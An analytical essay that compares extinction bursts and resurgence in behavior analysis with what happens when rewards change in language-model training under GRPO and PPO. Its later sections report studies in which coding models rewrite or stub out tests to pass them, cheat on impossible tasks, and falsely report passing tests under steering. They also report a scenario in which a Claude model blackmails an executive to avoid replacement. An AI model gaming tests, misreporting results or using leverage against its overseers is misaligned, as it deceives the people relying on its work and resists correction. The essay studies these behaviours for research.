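Most patients don't show a burst. In *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995), Lerman and Iwata examined 113 sets of extinction data and found bursts in 24 percent. The figure was 36 percent when extinction was the only treatment and 12 percent when therapists combined it with another treatment, such as rewarding a different behavior.

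*Side effects of extinction* (Lerman, Iwata and Wallace, 1999) examined 41 cases of self-injury. Nearly half showed a burst or an increase in aggression, and again these effects were much less common when extinction was combined with other treatments. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier 24 percent, because it also counts patients who became aggressive without a burst.

*Descriptive characteristics of extinction bursts* (Muething, Cariveau and colleagues, 2024), a third review, covered 108 patients and again found bursts in 24 percent. But this time the other parts of the treatment made no consistent difference. All three reviews rely on existing records, and if therapists used the fuller packages for the hardest cases, a real benefit might not show up in the records.

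Muething and colleagues also found that bursts shrank from session to session during extinction. But when patients returned to the old conditions and then restarted treatment, their bursts were no smaller or shorter than before.

Rats seem to learn from repeated extinction. *Shaping the extinction burst* (2026) describes 20 rats that went through several rounds in which every response earned three pellets until the pellets stopped. When bursting brought the pellets back, the rats kept bursting each time the food stopped. When it didn't, the bursts gradually faded, and none appeared when the rats later learned a new kind of response. A father who holds out for ten minutes and then hands over the toy at the loudest scream may be teaching his daughter to scream loudly whenever he stops giving her toys.

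### Why behavior might surge

The traditional explanation is frustration. According to *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, blocking an expected reward makes people and animals try harder at first, then give up if the blocking continues. People have reported feeling more frustrated and more motivated while responding faster and with more force.

One weakness of this explanation is that frustration should follow the loss of nearly any reward, but bursts follow only some losses. Frustration can also explain the opposite result, a drop in responding. Skinner thought frustrated pigeons pecked less because they were cooing, flapping and hurrying about the cage.

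A newer theory explains the surge without appealing to emotion. In this account, the learner no longer spends time collecting the reward once it ends, and some of that time goes to the old behavior until the behavior loses its value.

If a rat takes two seconds to press a lever and four seconds to eat the pellet that each press earns, it presses ten times a minute. When the pellets stop, it can press 30 times a minute without moving any faster. If each pellet had required five presses, the rat would have pressed about 21 times a minute, and its rate could rise by only 40 percent. So the theory predicts the biggest bursts in animals that earned food with every response, and smaller bursts when another reward takes up the time once spent eating.

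Nist and Shahan (2021), in *The extinction burst*, reanalyzed data from their own laboratory and ran two new experiments with rats. They found more bursts when they included eating time in calculating the rate of pressing before extinction. Including it lowers that rate, which makes it easier to exceed. They also found many more bursts when they looked at the first minute without food than when they averaged over the whole session.

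Toler (2025), in *Extinction Bursts Reexamined*, tested rats and pigeons that had earned food for every response. Every animal showed a burst when Toler counted all responses, but none did when Toler left out the responses that would have overlapped with eating. In a smaller thesis, *An Analysis of the Effects of Extinction Relative to Baseline Measures*, Keister (2021) found one burst in five transitions to extinction, and that burst shrank when Keister excluded eating time.

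In Toler's second experiment, pigeons underwent four kinds of extinction. Bursts were weaker when free food kept coming or when a different response earned it. This fits the theory about time, but it also fits frustration, since a pigeon that still gets food has less reason to be frustrated. The first experiment is better evidence for the theory about time because the animals lost their food and the surge still disappeared after the correction.

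Eating time can't explain why a learner would respond with more force, but force measurements can mislead too. In two older experiments, with children and with rats, the equipment stopped recording a push once it was strong enough to earn the reward. During extinction no push earned anything, so the equipment recorded every push in full. Alessandri and Lattal (2025) point out in *Response-force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion* that this difference in recording alone could have produced the apparent increase in force.

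They avoided the problem by recording force continuously while 15 students pressed a sensor with their thumbs for points worth one cent each. After the points stopped, only five students exceeded their highest force from the rewarded phase (leaving out its first two minutes), and one of those did so near the end of extinction. But nearly everyone's peak force was higher in the first minute without points than in the last minute with them. Several students had also pressed hardest at the start of each rewarded session. Since extinction began after a break, an early peak may have had nothing to do with losing the points.

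Yamada and colleagues proposed a third explanation, based on curiosity. In their model, surprise is itself rewarding. A lever that always gives food stops being surprising, but when the food fails to come, pressing the lever becomes interesting again. The extra interest fades as the animal gets used to getting no food.

*Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated* describes a hypothesis from Lambert and colleagues, who compare the responses a learner makes for a reward to a price. If a girl gets a toy for one request but would have made ten, she is willing to try harder when one request no longer works. If she was already near her limit, or had as many toys as she wanted, she has less reason to try harder. This could help explain why only some learners show a burst.

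Anselme and Güntürkün (2026) ask instead why animals would have evolved this tendency. They argue that losing a reward in the wild prompts exploration, which lets an animal find food again if there is any. That may be right, but it would be true whether the burst came from frustration, free time or curiosity.

Ordinary language-model training includes none of these causes. A model spends no time eating, and the software fixes the number of attempts, so a failed batch doesn't lead to more of them. A developer could add a bonus for surprising outcomes, which might produce something like the curiosity model's burst. Without that bonus, we have to work out what the update rule does.

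### What GRPO does when the reward stops

Suppose a trainer gave a model one point for each answer that opened with a compliment, such as "What a great question!" Once the compliment appears in 95 percent of answers, the trainer withdraws the point. If nothing else earns reward, all eight answers in every group score zero, so every advantage is zero and the compliment stays at 95 percent.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a more serious version of this problem. If all the responses in a group are unsafe but score equally, the reward does nothing to discourage them. The researchers trained the model on only 30 task prompts and returned to each about 80 times. They suggest that many prompts soon stopped contributing and that the few that still had mixed scores dominated the training. They didn't check this by counting the groups with equal scores.

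An animal can learn from getting no food after a response. Under GRPO, a model can learn from a score of zero only if another answer in the group scored differently. When the reward is withdrawn, every answer scores zero, so there is neither a burst of responding nor the decline that normally follows.

The penalty for moving away from the reference copy can change this. If the trainer made that copy before the model learned to give compliments, the penalty pulls the model back toward its earlier habits, and with no reward to oppose it, the compliments should slowly fade. If the trainer has since switched to a newer copy that also gives compliments, the penalty helps preserve them. Developers often make this penalty weak or leave it out, so it isn't a dependable way to remove a habit.

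Some variants of GRPO also treat uniform groups differently. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), DAPO discards these groups and samples new ones, which wouldn't help here because the new answers would also all score zero. Another variant, RL-ZVP, calculates advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. With RL-ZVP, the model would keep changing after the reward ended, and the compliments might become more or less common.

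Usually the trainer withdraws one reward and keeps others. If answers still earn a point for being correct, many groups will have mixed scores, but the compliment has no effect on correctness. The expected push on the compliment is therefore zero, and its frequency can drift up or down by chance.

The experiment with the flawed programming grader may show such drift. After hacks that were caught began to earn no more than ordinary failures, hacking rose in one run and fell in the other two. Chance can explain all three changes. A behavior analyst who saw only the run with the increase might suspect a burst, but hacking was still high at the end of that run, when a burst should have been subsiding.

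### When the value estimate lags

Many developers use proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second network learns to predict how well an answer will score. Its prediction, called the value estimate, replaces the group average as the baseline. When a reward ends, this network takes time to adjust. Until it does, it predicts scores that include the old reward, so every answer scores below the baseline. This looks much like disappointment, and PPO is the most promising place to look for a burst.

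Say the network still predicts 0.8 and every answer now scores zero. Each answer then has an advantage of −0.8. Let $q$ be the probability of a compliment, and let $z$ be 1 if an answer contains one and 0 if it doesn't. The expected push on the compliment from one answer is

$$E[(0 - 0.8)(z - q)] = -0.8\,(E[z] - q) = 0,$$

because the average of $z$ is $q$. Pushing down an answer with a compliment makes compliments less likely, but pushing down an answer without one makes them more likely, and on average the two cancel.

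A single group can still give a push. With compliments in 95 percent of answers, these are the possible results for a group of eight:

| Answers with a compliment | Chance | Push on the compliment |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.3% | −0.32 |
| 7 | 27.9% | +0.48 |
| 6 | 5.1% | +1.28 |
| 5 or fewer | 0.6% | +2.08 or more |

Two groups in three weaken the compliment slightly, and the rest strengthen it by a larger amount. A few strengthening groups in a row might produce a brief rise, but across many copies of the model the rises and falls would cancel out. The noise also shrinks as the network catches up. If the network's prediction drops by a tenth at each update, all the pushes during the lag typically add up to only about 1.1 in either direction.

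In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found that the baseline can change where a learner ends up, even though it doesn't change the expected update. In one simulation, a learner chose among options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and at the start it nearly always chose the worthless one. With a low baseline, almost anything the learner tried had a positive advantage, so it quickly settled into repeating its early choices, and some of the 15 runs got stuck on the second-best option. With a high baseline, most choices had a negative advantage, so the learner kept moving away from whatever it had just done, and all 15 runs reached the best option.

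Chung and colleagues saw the same pattern when a simulated agent had to cross four rooms to find the best of three goals. Agents with higher baselines kept their behavior varied for longer and tended to earn more. A lagging value estimate is a baseline that is too high, so this evidence suggests it should make a model's behavior a little more varied rather than make the model repeat the old habit more often. The added variety could help in these simulations because the options were worth different amounts, but it can't help when no option earns a reward.

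A follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), found that a value baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive. If the baseline is badly out of date when the trainer changes the reward, it provides less of this benefit.

The calculation above assumes that the software compares the final score with a prediction made before the compliment. Many versions of PPO also use changes in the prediction during the answer. Suppose the network predicts 0.6 before the answer begins and 0.8 after it reads the compliment. The software may then credit the compliment with a gain of 0.2, although compliments are no longer rewarded, and assign the shortfall to later words. The habit can keep growing until the network stops predicting a higher score after a compliment. But this growth only continues the old training for a few more steps, whereas a burst should be a faster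 rise than the habit showed while it was still rewarded.

### Rewarding something else

Once compliments no longer earn a point, nothing in the reward favors plain answers. The simplest remedy is to give plain answers a point. If 5 percent of answers are plain, about 34 percent of groups of eight will contain at least one. In those groups the plain answers get a positive advantage, unless all eight are plain, so compliments start to become less common. Progress then speeds up because more groups contain a plain answer. Once 20 percent of answers are plain, 83 percent of groups contain at least one.

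Behavior analysts call this differential reinforcement. With patients, it matters a great deal whether a therapist rewards a better behavior or punishes the old one. Under GRPO, the choice makes no difference here because only the differences between rewards within the group count. Giving plain answers 1 and compliments 0 produces the same advantages as giving plain answers 0 and compliments −1.

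For the same reason, a penalty has no effect when every answer incurs it. If eight answers each lose a point, their mean reward is −1 and their advantages are all zero. The advantages would still be zero if each answer lost 100 points. A trainer may penalize compliments heavily and still see no change, because the model never produces an answer without one.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) suggests dropping the comparison with the group and always giving +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. In a group of eight compliments, each would then get −1. If the model gives plain answers 5 percent of the time, this produces a push of 0.4 toward them, even though the group contains none. This works because plain answers would not be penalized if they occurred. At 0.1 percent, the push is only 0.008, which is nearly useless, and at zero there is no push. When plain answers are that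 rare or absent, the trainer has to demonstrate one first.

An experiment on simulated agents, which weren't language models, shows how a behavior can outlast its cause for a similar reason. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) altered the agents' learning to produce behavior resembling anxiety, addiction and several other disorders, then removed the alteration. The addiction-like behavior stopped, but the anxiety-like behavior persisted because the agents still earned enough reward by avoiding risk and never retried the route they avoided, which was harmless.

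The case for rewarding an alternative behavior is therefore stronger for models than for patients. Extinction often works alone in patients, though rewarding an alternative may make it gentler. Withdrawing the only reward has no effect on a model trained with GRPO, whereas rewarding an alternative removes the habit.

### Eruptions in models that use tools

One recent finding does look like a burst. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained language models on tasks that take many actions in a row: simulated household chores and shopping on a simulated website. At first the models' entropy fell as they learned to write valid commands. Then it rose sharply, fell again, and in many runs repeated the cycle. The eruptions often came as rewards leveled off or dropped. During an eruption, models repeated sentences and picked product features that weren't on the page.

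Li, Im and Li attribute the eruptions to how the models represented their attempts internally. The representations of successful and failed attempts at these tasks were similar, so an update that made a failure less likely also made similar successes less likely. The model then spread its probability over a wider range of attempts, which were easier to tell apart. The successes recovered, and the model increasingly favored them until its attempts were too similar again.

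To test this, they added a training signal that makes the internal representations of right and wrong attempts easier to separate, and it reduced the eruptions. On the shopping task, a one-billion-weight Llama model collapsed to zero successes under ordinary GRPO but succeeded 80 percent of the time with the extra signal. Most other models gained less. The seven-billion-weight Qwen model, for example, went from 77 to 80 percent.

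This is not a counterpart of the extinction burst. Nobody withdrew a reward, since a correct purchase earned as much during an eruption as before it. A leveling reward could mean that more groups had identical scores, but such groups provide no learning signal, so they can't cause a surge. The models' behavior became more varied and the actions that had earned reward became less likely, whereas in a burst the previously rewarded behavior becomes more frequent. The remedy also differs, because therapists have no reason to make a child's successes and failures easier to tell apart when a reward ends.

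The eruptions have more in common with accidental reinforcement. A model that repeats its sentences sometimes still buys the right product, and the reward then strengthens both the repetition and the purchase. Some bad habits that models picked up during an eruption lasted after it ended.

No study appears to have recorded a true burst in a language model after a reward ended, and the update rules described here give no reason to expect one. An easy experiment could test for it. A trainer could reward a habit until it appears in about half of the answers, which leaves room for a rise, and then make 20 copies of the model. All 20 would still be rewarded for correct answers, but only ten would keep the reward for the habit. The trainer would count the habit at every step, because a test every hundred steps could miss a short burst, much as whole-session averages hid bursts in rats. A burst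 would have occurred if the habit rose faster in the copies that had lost the reward and then fell.

### Rewards that came only sometimes

Animals and people often keep up a behavior longer after a reward ends if the reward came only some of the time. In *Evaluating the Effects of Continuous vs. Partial Reinforcement on Extinction Performance* (Mohamed, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), people pressed buttons for points. In one condition every press on the target button earned points, and in the other a press earned them only about every ten seconds. When the points stopped, most participants kept pressing longer in the second condition. They also pressed more on buttons that had never earned anything.

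A likely reason is that a learner takes longer to notice the change when rewards were occasional. If every press has been rewarded, a single failure is a sign of change. If one press in ten has been rewarded at random, ten presses in a row will all fail 35 percent of the time even if nothing has changed, and the chance doesn't fall below 5 percent until 29 in a row.

GRPO keeps no such record of past rewards. If no response earns a reward, training leaves the habit unchanged, whether the reward used to come always or rarely. A value network does retain some effect of past rewards. If it predicted a reward of 0.1 before the rewards stopped, the advantages are first −0.1, and if it predicted 1, they are −1. The expected update is zero in both cases, so the earlier reward rate affects only the noise, which is lower when the reward was rare.

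How often a behavior succeeds matters while it is still being rewarded. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that the advantage of a correct answer is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct answers in its group, so a rare success gets a large advantage. But *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds that the size of the whole group's update depends on the standard deviation of its scores, which is 0.33 with one success in eight and 0.5 with four. An even split therefore changes the model more than a rare success does. Both effects concern how fast a habit grows, and neither makes it last longer once the reward is gone.

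So far, intermittent reward in models resembles intermittent reward in animals only in name, and models might, if anything, show the reverse of the animal effect. Rewarding every compliment favors compliments over plain answers more strongly than rewarding every second one, so after the same amount of training compliments will probably be more common. Suppose they appear in 99 percent of answers under constant reward and 95 percent under occasional reward. When the trainer begins to reward plain answers, only 7.7 percent of groups of eight answers will contain one in the first model, compared with 34 percent in the second, so the constantly rewarded habit would take longer to remove. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the prediction could fail if the two schedules changed the weights in other ways.

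### Retiring a reward

A trainer who wants to withdraw a reward has to do it before release or retrain the model afterward. While the weights are frozen, the model stays just as likely to give compliments, no matter how many go unrewarded.

The following procedure comes mostly from the calculations above, since no experiment has tested it as a whole.

1. **Count the habit first.** The trainer should save a copy of the model and measure the habit on a fixed set of tasks, including some where the old reward never applied. OpenAI's goblins turned up in such places and outlasted the reward that had favored them.

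2. **Decide what should replace it and see whether the model ever does that.** If the replacement appears in less than about 1 percent of answers, more than nine groups in ten will contain no example to reward. A few demonstrations are likely to help more than a longer run.

3. **Reward the replacement on the same tasks where the habit appears.** Under GRPO, rewarding plain answers to history questions gives no direct push against compliments on physics questions, although the shared weights may carry some of the change across.

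4. **Bring the value estimate up to date.** If the method uses one, the trainer can score a batch of answers under the new rules and train the second network on those before changing the model itself. This shortens the period in which an outdated prediction adds noise or keeps crediting the old habit.

5. **Follow the habit as well as the reward.** A flat reward curve may mean that the model has finished learning or that every answer still contains the habit. Only the count can tell these apart.

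6. **Don't bring the old reward back halfway.** If the habit rises for a few steps, the trainer may be tempted to restore the reward and start again more gently. In the rats, giving in like this kept the bursts alive. A model has no burst to learn, as far as anyone knows, but the restored reward would train the habit directly. Going back to the saved copy is safer.

7. **Keep rewarding the replacement until the habit is rare, and count again after any later training.** In *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* (Briggs, Fisher and colleagues, 2018), destructive behavior returned in 19 of 25 cases when therapists began to reward its replacement less often.

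## When honest effort earns too little

Old behavior can return even if nobody rewards it again. Briggs and colleagues, who reported the 19 returns in 25 cases, examined the records of 20 patients aged two to 19. The patients had learned to ask for things they used to get by hitting or by hurting themselves. At first, asking worked every time. The therapists then introduced periods when it didn't, because no parent can provide a toy or a break at every request. The destructive behavior tended to return at this stage.

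In behavior analysis, resurgence is the return of an earlier rewarded behavior when the behavior that replaced it earns less. It differs from an extinction burst, which follows the loss of a behavior's own reward. In resurgence, the old behavior lost its reward some time before its replacement started losing reward.

The therapists made 111 reductions in the reward for asking, and destructive behavior returned after 47 of them. It returned at least once in all eight cases where it had originally got the patient out of a task. When it returned, its highest rate rose from an average of 13 percent to 66 percent of the rate before treatment.

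The count of 47 is weaker evidence than it looks. Briggs and colleagues counted a return if any of the first three sessions after a reduction had a higher rate of destructive behavior than each of the last five sessions before it. If the rates only fluctuated randomly, one of the three later sessions would have the highest rate of the eight 37.5 percent of the time, which is close to the 42 percent they found. The real chance rate is below 37.5 percent, because sessions without any destructive behavior tie at zero. The fivefold rise is more persuasive, although it covers only the reductions that were followed by a return.

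### What makes a return less likely

Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2018), in *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory*, tried to prevent resurgence with a theory that compares a habit to a moving object. Rewards add mass to the habit and make it harder to stop. The theory's surprising claim is that rewards for asking add mass to hitting too, because the child gets them in the same place. The equation is

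$$\frac{B_t}{B_0} = 10^{-t\,(c + d\,r + p\,R_a)/\sqrt{r + R_a}}.$$

Here $B_0$ is the rate of the old behavior before treatment and $B_t$ is its rate after $t$ sessions without reward. The old behavior used to earn $r$ rewards an hour, and the replacement earns $R_a$. The constants $c$ and $d$ describe the effects of ending the old reward, and $p$ describes how strongly the new reward suppresses the old behavior. When the new reward stops, $pR_a$ drops out of the numerator, but $R_a$ stays in the denominator because the child has already received those rewards.

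Suppose, for illustration, that $c = 1$, $d = 0.001$, $p = 0.05$, $r = 90$ and $R_a = 180$. The old behavior is then practically gone after ten sessions. If asking stops earning rewards at that point, the equation predicts that the old behavior will return to 22 percent of its original rate. Rewarding the replacement a quarter as often would reduce this to 12 percent, and tripling the number of sessions would reduce it to 1 percent.

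Fisher and colleagues gave four autistic children both the ordinary treatment and a version with three changes. In the changed version, they rewarded destructive behavior less often before treatment, rewarded asking less often during treatment, and gave three times as many treatment sessions. After each treatment, the therapists stopped rewarding asking altogether. Destructive behavior returned less strongly after the changed version. In three-year-old Corey, it averaged 11 percent of its earlier rate, compared with 59 percent after the ordinary treatment.

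The research group later tested the changes separately. Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory*, pooled the results for 21 children whose destructive behavior had returned after at least one version of the treatment. These are the numbers of children in whom each change reduced the return:

| Change to the treatment | Measured against the child's earlier rate | Measured in acts per minute |
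|---|---|---|
| Rarer reward for destructive behavior beforehand | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Rarer reward for asking | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Three times as many sessions | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All three changes | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The two measures disagree because changing the reward before treatment can also change how often the child hits. If a child hit eight times a minute before treatment under one schedule and four times under the other, two hits a minute would be a quarter of the first rate but half of the second. A therapist must worry about the number of hits, and by that measure even the combined treatment failed for two of six children.

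Mitteer and colleagues conclude that the theory is an imperfect guide and point to a rival theory based on choice. It holds that a learner divides its behavior among the options according to what each has earned, with recent rewards counting for more. When asking stops working, hitting becomes relatively more attractive, even if hitting earns nothing either. Mitteer and colleagues also recommend giving the child a clear signal of when asking will work, which has reduced resurgence in other experiments.

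Teaching a child more ways to ask doesn't seem to prevent problem behavior from returning. In *The Impact of Teaching Multiple Responses on Resurgence of Target Behavior*, Loder-Lafferty, Zangrillo and colleagues (2025) taught some of their eight participants one way to ask and others several, such as touching a card or pressing a button that speaks. When asking stopped working, problem behavior returned in both groups, with no consistent difference in severity, but the participants with several ways to ask kept asking for longer.

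### Two coding models that went back to hacking

A model trained with GRPO shouldn't show resurgence of this kind, because it doesn't change when neither the old behavior nor its replacement earns anything. But the old behavior can return if it still earns reward, as hacking does while the loophole stays open.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) deliberately left such a loophole open. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the tests, though nobody suggested it, and a successful rewrite earned the same 3.5 points as a correct program.

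Both models went through three phases. In the first ten steps or so, many responses rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed because the new tests still checked the program's output and the model's own program couldn't pass them. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly but seldom succeeded. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, but now they replaced the checks with print statements that could never fail. Hacking then dominated the rest of training. The pattern held for both models with five random seeds.

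Resurgence in the strict sense requires that the returning behavior was once established by reward. What Wu and Tang call a rebound doesn't meet this requirement, because the early hacks mostly failed and the hack that later took over was a different one. Khalifa and colleagues write that hacking "resurfaces" in the reward stage after a model learns it from demonstrations, but this isn't strict resurgence either, because those demonstrations had earned the model no reward.

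Wu and Tang's own explanation is that hacking took over because honest work earned relatively little. A short calculation shows how this could produce all three phases. Suppose every program compiles, a hack passes with probability $h$, and an honest attempt passes with probability $s$. The average difference in reward between hacking and honest work is then

$$(0.5 + 3h) - (0.5 + 3s) = 3(h - s).$$

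If early hacks pass 2 percent of the time and honest attempts pass 10 percent, the difference is −0.24 and hacking declines. If the print statements then pass 95 percent of the time, the difference rises to +2.55 and hacking spreads, even if the model has no memory of earlier rewards for hacking.

Wu and Tang tested the explanation by switching to easy and medium problems. Phi now kept solving problems honestly and never went back to hacking, while Llama solved fewer and did go back. Next, they limited how many correct programs could influence each update, trying limits of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 out of the 256 attempts in each step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. Limiting correct programs is the better test because it only reduces what the model learns from honest success, whereas changing the problems could also change how easy they are to hack.

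The calculation doesn't explain why Phi stayed honest on the easier problems. Even if it solved half of them, a hack that works 95 percent of the time would earn more. But a model has to try the hack before it can learn it, and honest successes slow that learning down. If one hack passes in a group of 16 and the other 15 programs fail, its advantage is +3.87. If eight honest programs also pass, the hack's advantage is only +0.88, and each honest program gets the same. Phi may have settled into honest solutions before it had tried the working hack often enough, in which case it could still have learned to hack in a longer run.

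To test whether the early failed hacks matter, a trainer could block access to the tests for the first 25 steps in some copies of the model and then allow it. If those copies start using the print statements as quickly as the others, the failed hacks contributed nothing. If they take much longer, the model may have learned something about rewriting tests from the failures.

By the end of training, Phi hacked 99.9 percent of the time when it could. It had spent most of its training learning to cheat instead of to program. Without access to the tests, it solved only 1.2 percent of the test problems, compared with 15.2 percent for a copy that never had access to them during training.

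Wu and Tang found a pattern inside the model that was stronger when a text described taking a shortcut. They reduced the hacking by cutting the reward of responses where this pattern was unusually strong. Phi's hacking fell to 24.9 percent and Llama's from 78.9 to 15.1 percent. Using a second language model to judge whether each response was exploiting the tests reduced hacking to 31.6 percent for Phi and 23.6 percent for Llama. Wu and Tang acknowledge that it would be simpler to stop the model from editing the tests, but trainers don't always know where the loopholes are.

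### Failure within a single task

A model can also start cheating partway through a task, even though its weights are not changing. When tests fail, the failure message becomes part of the text that influences what the model writes next.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model as failures accumulate. They had three models each write short stories about people doing 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning an old piano or recovering data from a broken backup. The work went well in some stories and badly in others. The instructions forbade emotional words and any direct statement of how the work was going, and none of the stories involved cheating.

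As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over the stories that went badly, subtracted the average for the stories that went well, and removed patterns that also varied in neutral conversations. The result was a direction in the space of activations, which they call task badness. They could measure how far a model's activations had moved along it at any point in a task.

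To check the measure, they told the models that a fix had failed the tests for the $N$th time and that the run had taken $M$ seconds. The measure rose with the number of failures, leveling off at about ten, but did not rise with the number of seconds. The rise was therefore due to failure and not just to larger numbers.

The programming tasks came mostly from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), whose tests contradict each other or the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time, cheated on 54 percent of one set of these tasks. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared 48 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B cheated with 48 in which it didn't. In the runs with cheating, task badness rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the activations' total size in the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test. It hardly rose in the other runs. After the tampering, task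 badness fell almost to its level in runs on solvable tasks.

In 73 percent of the honest runs, task badness at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated, so no particular level made cheating inevitable. The rise in task badness was more informative than its level. When one cheating run was compared with one honest run, the cheating run had the larger rise about 77 percent of the time.

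The researchers then changed the activations directly. On one task, Qwen cheated in 97 percent of runs. Subtracting a moderate amount of task badness reduced the rate to 39 percent with little effect on general ability. Subtracting desperation, a direction built from emotional stories, reduced it only to 64 percent, and subtracting a random direction made no difference. On another task, adding task badness raised cheating from 41 to 87 percent.

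Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating completely, but for a bad reason: in 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that the tests had passed right after reading that they had failed. With the moderate amount, it still recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy and kept trying honest fixes.

The three models behaved differently. In Gemma-4-31B, task badness also rose before the model cheated on an impossible programming task, though less strongly, and subtracting it reduced cheating from 42 to 20 percent. Subtracting it made no clear difference in a business task where the model could copy a competitor's work. That task's instructions didn't clearly forbid copying, so the model may not have treated it as cheating.

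In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in all the failing runs, whether or not the model cheated. Subtracting it reduced cheating from 18.7 to 4 percent on a difficult programming problem, but one of two random directions reduced cheating further, to 1 run in 146. That random direction made the model write three times as much and solve more problems honestly. The drop in cheating in this model therefore can't be attributed specifically to task badness.

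Even for Qwen, the steering was about ten times as strong as the natural rise before a hack, and the fall from 97 to 39 percent comes from one task. The experiment shows that this internal state can influence cheating, but it probably accounts for only part of the cheating that happens without steering.

### Desperation and other kinds of pressure

This method builds on Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), in which researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and found the activation pattern that went with each one. In one test, the model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failure, spiked when the model considered a shortcut that would work only on the test cases, and subsided once the shortcut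 passed the tests.

Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more on a set of such tasks, and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less. Weakening "calm" also produced outbursts in capital letters. But strengthening "desperate" could increase cheating just as much while the written reasoning stayed composed, so a person reading it might see no warning. Anthropic stresses that these results don't show whether the model feels anything.

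Simply telling a model that it is under pressure may have little effect on whether it cheats. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. Some prompts included a mention of repeated failure or a threat of shutdown, but neither had a reliable effect on cheating across 600 runs. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 percent of its runs, Qwen in 69 percent and DeepSeek in 65 percent.

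This doesn't refute the work on task badness, because a sentence about earlier failures differs from dozens of failed attempts, and models that never or nearly always cheat leave little room to detect a change. But it makes pressure look less important than unclear instructions. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification overrides any test that contradicts it, cheating stopped in all 280 runs with seven models.

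### Aggression, variety and giving up

Losing a reward can make people and animals aggressive. One review that Briggs and colleagues cite found aggression in 29 percent of cases when extinction was the only treatment. This aggression is a poor analogy for cheating on a test, because a model that rewrites a test gets it to pass, while a boy who hits his therapist when a toy stops coming may gain nothing by it.

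One result from Anthropic does look more like aggression. In a scenario set at a fictional company, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Moderately strengthening the model's "angry" pattern increased blackmail, but strengthening it further led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. The researchers produced these changes by altering the model's activations, so the result doesn't show that failure makes a model aggressive.

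The closer comparison is with the rats that spread their presses over more levers when the milk stopped. A model that has failed many times also drops the approach it was repeating and tries another, which may be forbidden. But nobody measured whether task badness made the models' honest attempts more varied, and switching from fixing the program to editing the test is only one kind of variety.

With more task badness, Qwen gave up on honest fixes sooner, whereas in an extinction burst it would have submitted them faster or for longer. When task badness was lower, the runs that still cheated did so at a median of turn 62 instead of turn 45.

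The likeness to extinction is therefore partial at best. Repeated failure comes before the change in both cases, but the model hasn't lost a reward during the task. It has read a message that the tests failed, and it may respond as people do in the texts it learned from, or as earlier reward training taught it to. The remedy that worked best for models was a sentence of clarification, which wouldn't help a rat because it depends on understanding language.

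Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues worry that training could make matters worse if cheating both relieves the internal state and earns reward. Reward alone is enough. If a model tends to cheat after ten failures and the cheating passes, GRPO makes that whole sequence more likely, regardless of how the activations change afterward.

### Keeping honest work worthwhile

The most direct lesson is to give the model tasks it can solve honestly. Wu and Tang tested this by switching to easier problems, which worked for one of two models. A trainer can also replace problems that the model never solves and remove tasks whose reference solution fails the tests, since only cheating can earn a reward on those. These changes reduce the incentive to cheat, but cheating can still earn a reward on the tasks that remain.

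Clear instructions about conflicts have stronger support, from the 280 runs without cheating. Those runs tested models in use, so they don't show whether the same sentence would keep a model honest through hundreds of training steps that reward cheating.

After any change to the reward, the trainer should watch for old habits to return. Therapists have good reason to do this, but nobody seems to have tested it as a routine for language models. A single check isn't enough, since a trainer who looked only at step 20 in Wu and Tang's results would have seen hacking in decline. The trainer also has to look for new versions of the hack, because a search for the old test rewrites could miss the print statements.

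*Resurgence of Severe Challenging Behavior and Schedule Thinning* (Strohmeier, Thuman and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways for therapists to make a reward rarer: in small steps, in one jump, or by briefly trying the final schedule to decide on the next step. Trainers could borrow the third method by briefly training a copy of the model with the final reward before changing the main run. This is untested in models, but it would take little compute, and a bad result would affect only the copy.

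A model also needs a way to stop and admit failure. If only success earns a reward, admitting failure earns the same as a wrong answer, and it gets a negative advantage whenever another attempt in the group succeeds. Demonstrations alone may not keep a model admitting failure. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) taught models to report failure in the imitation stage, then rewarded only success, and found that the reporting was unstable.

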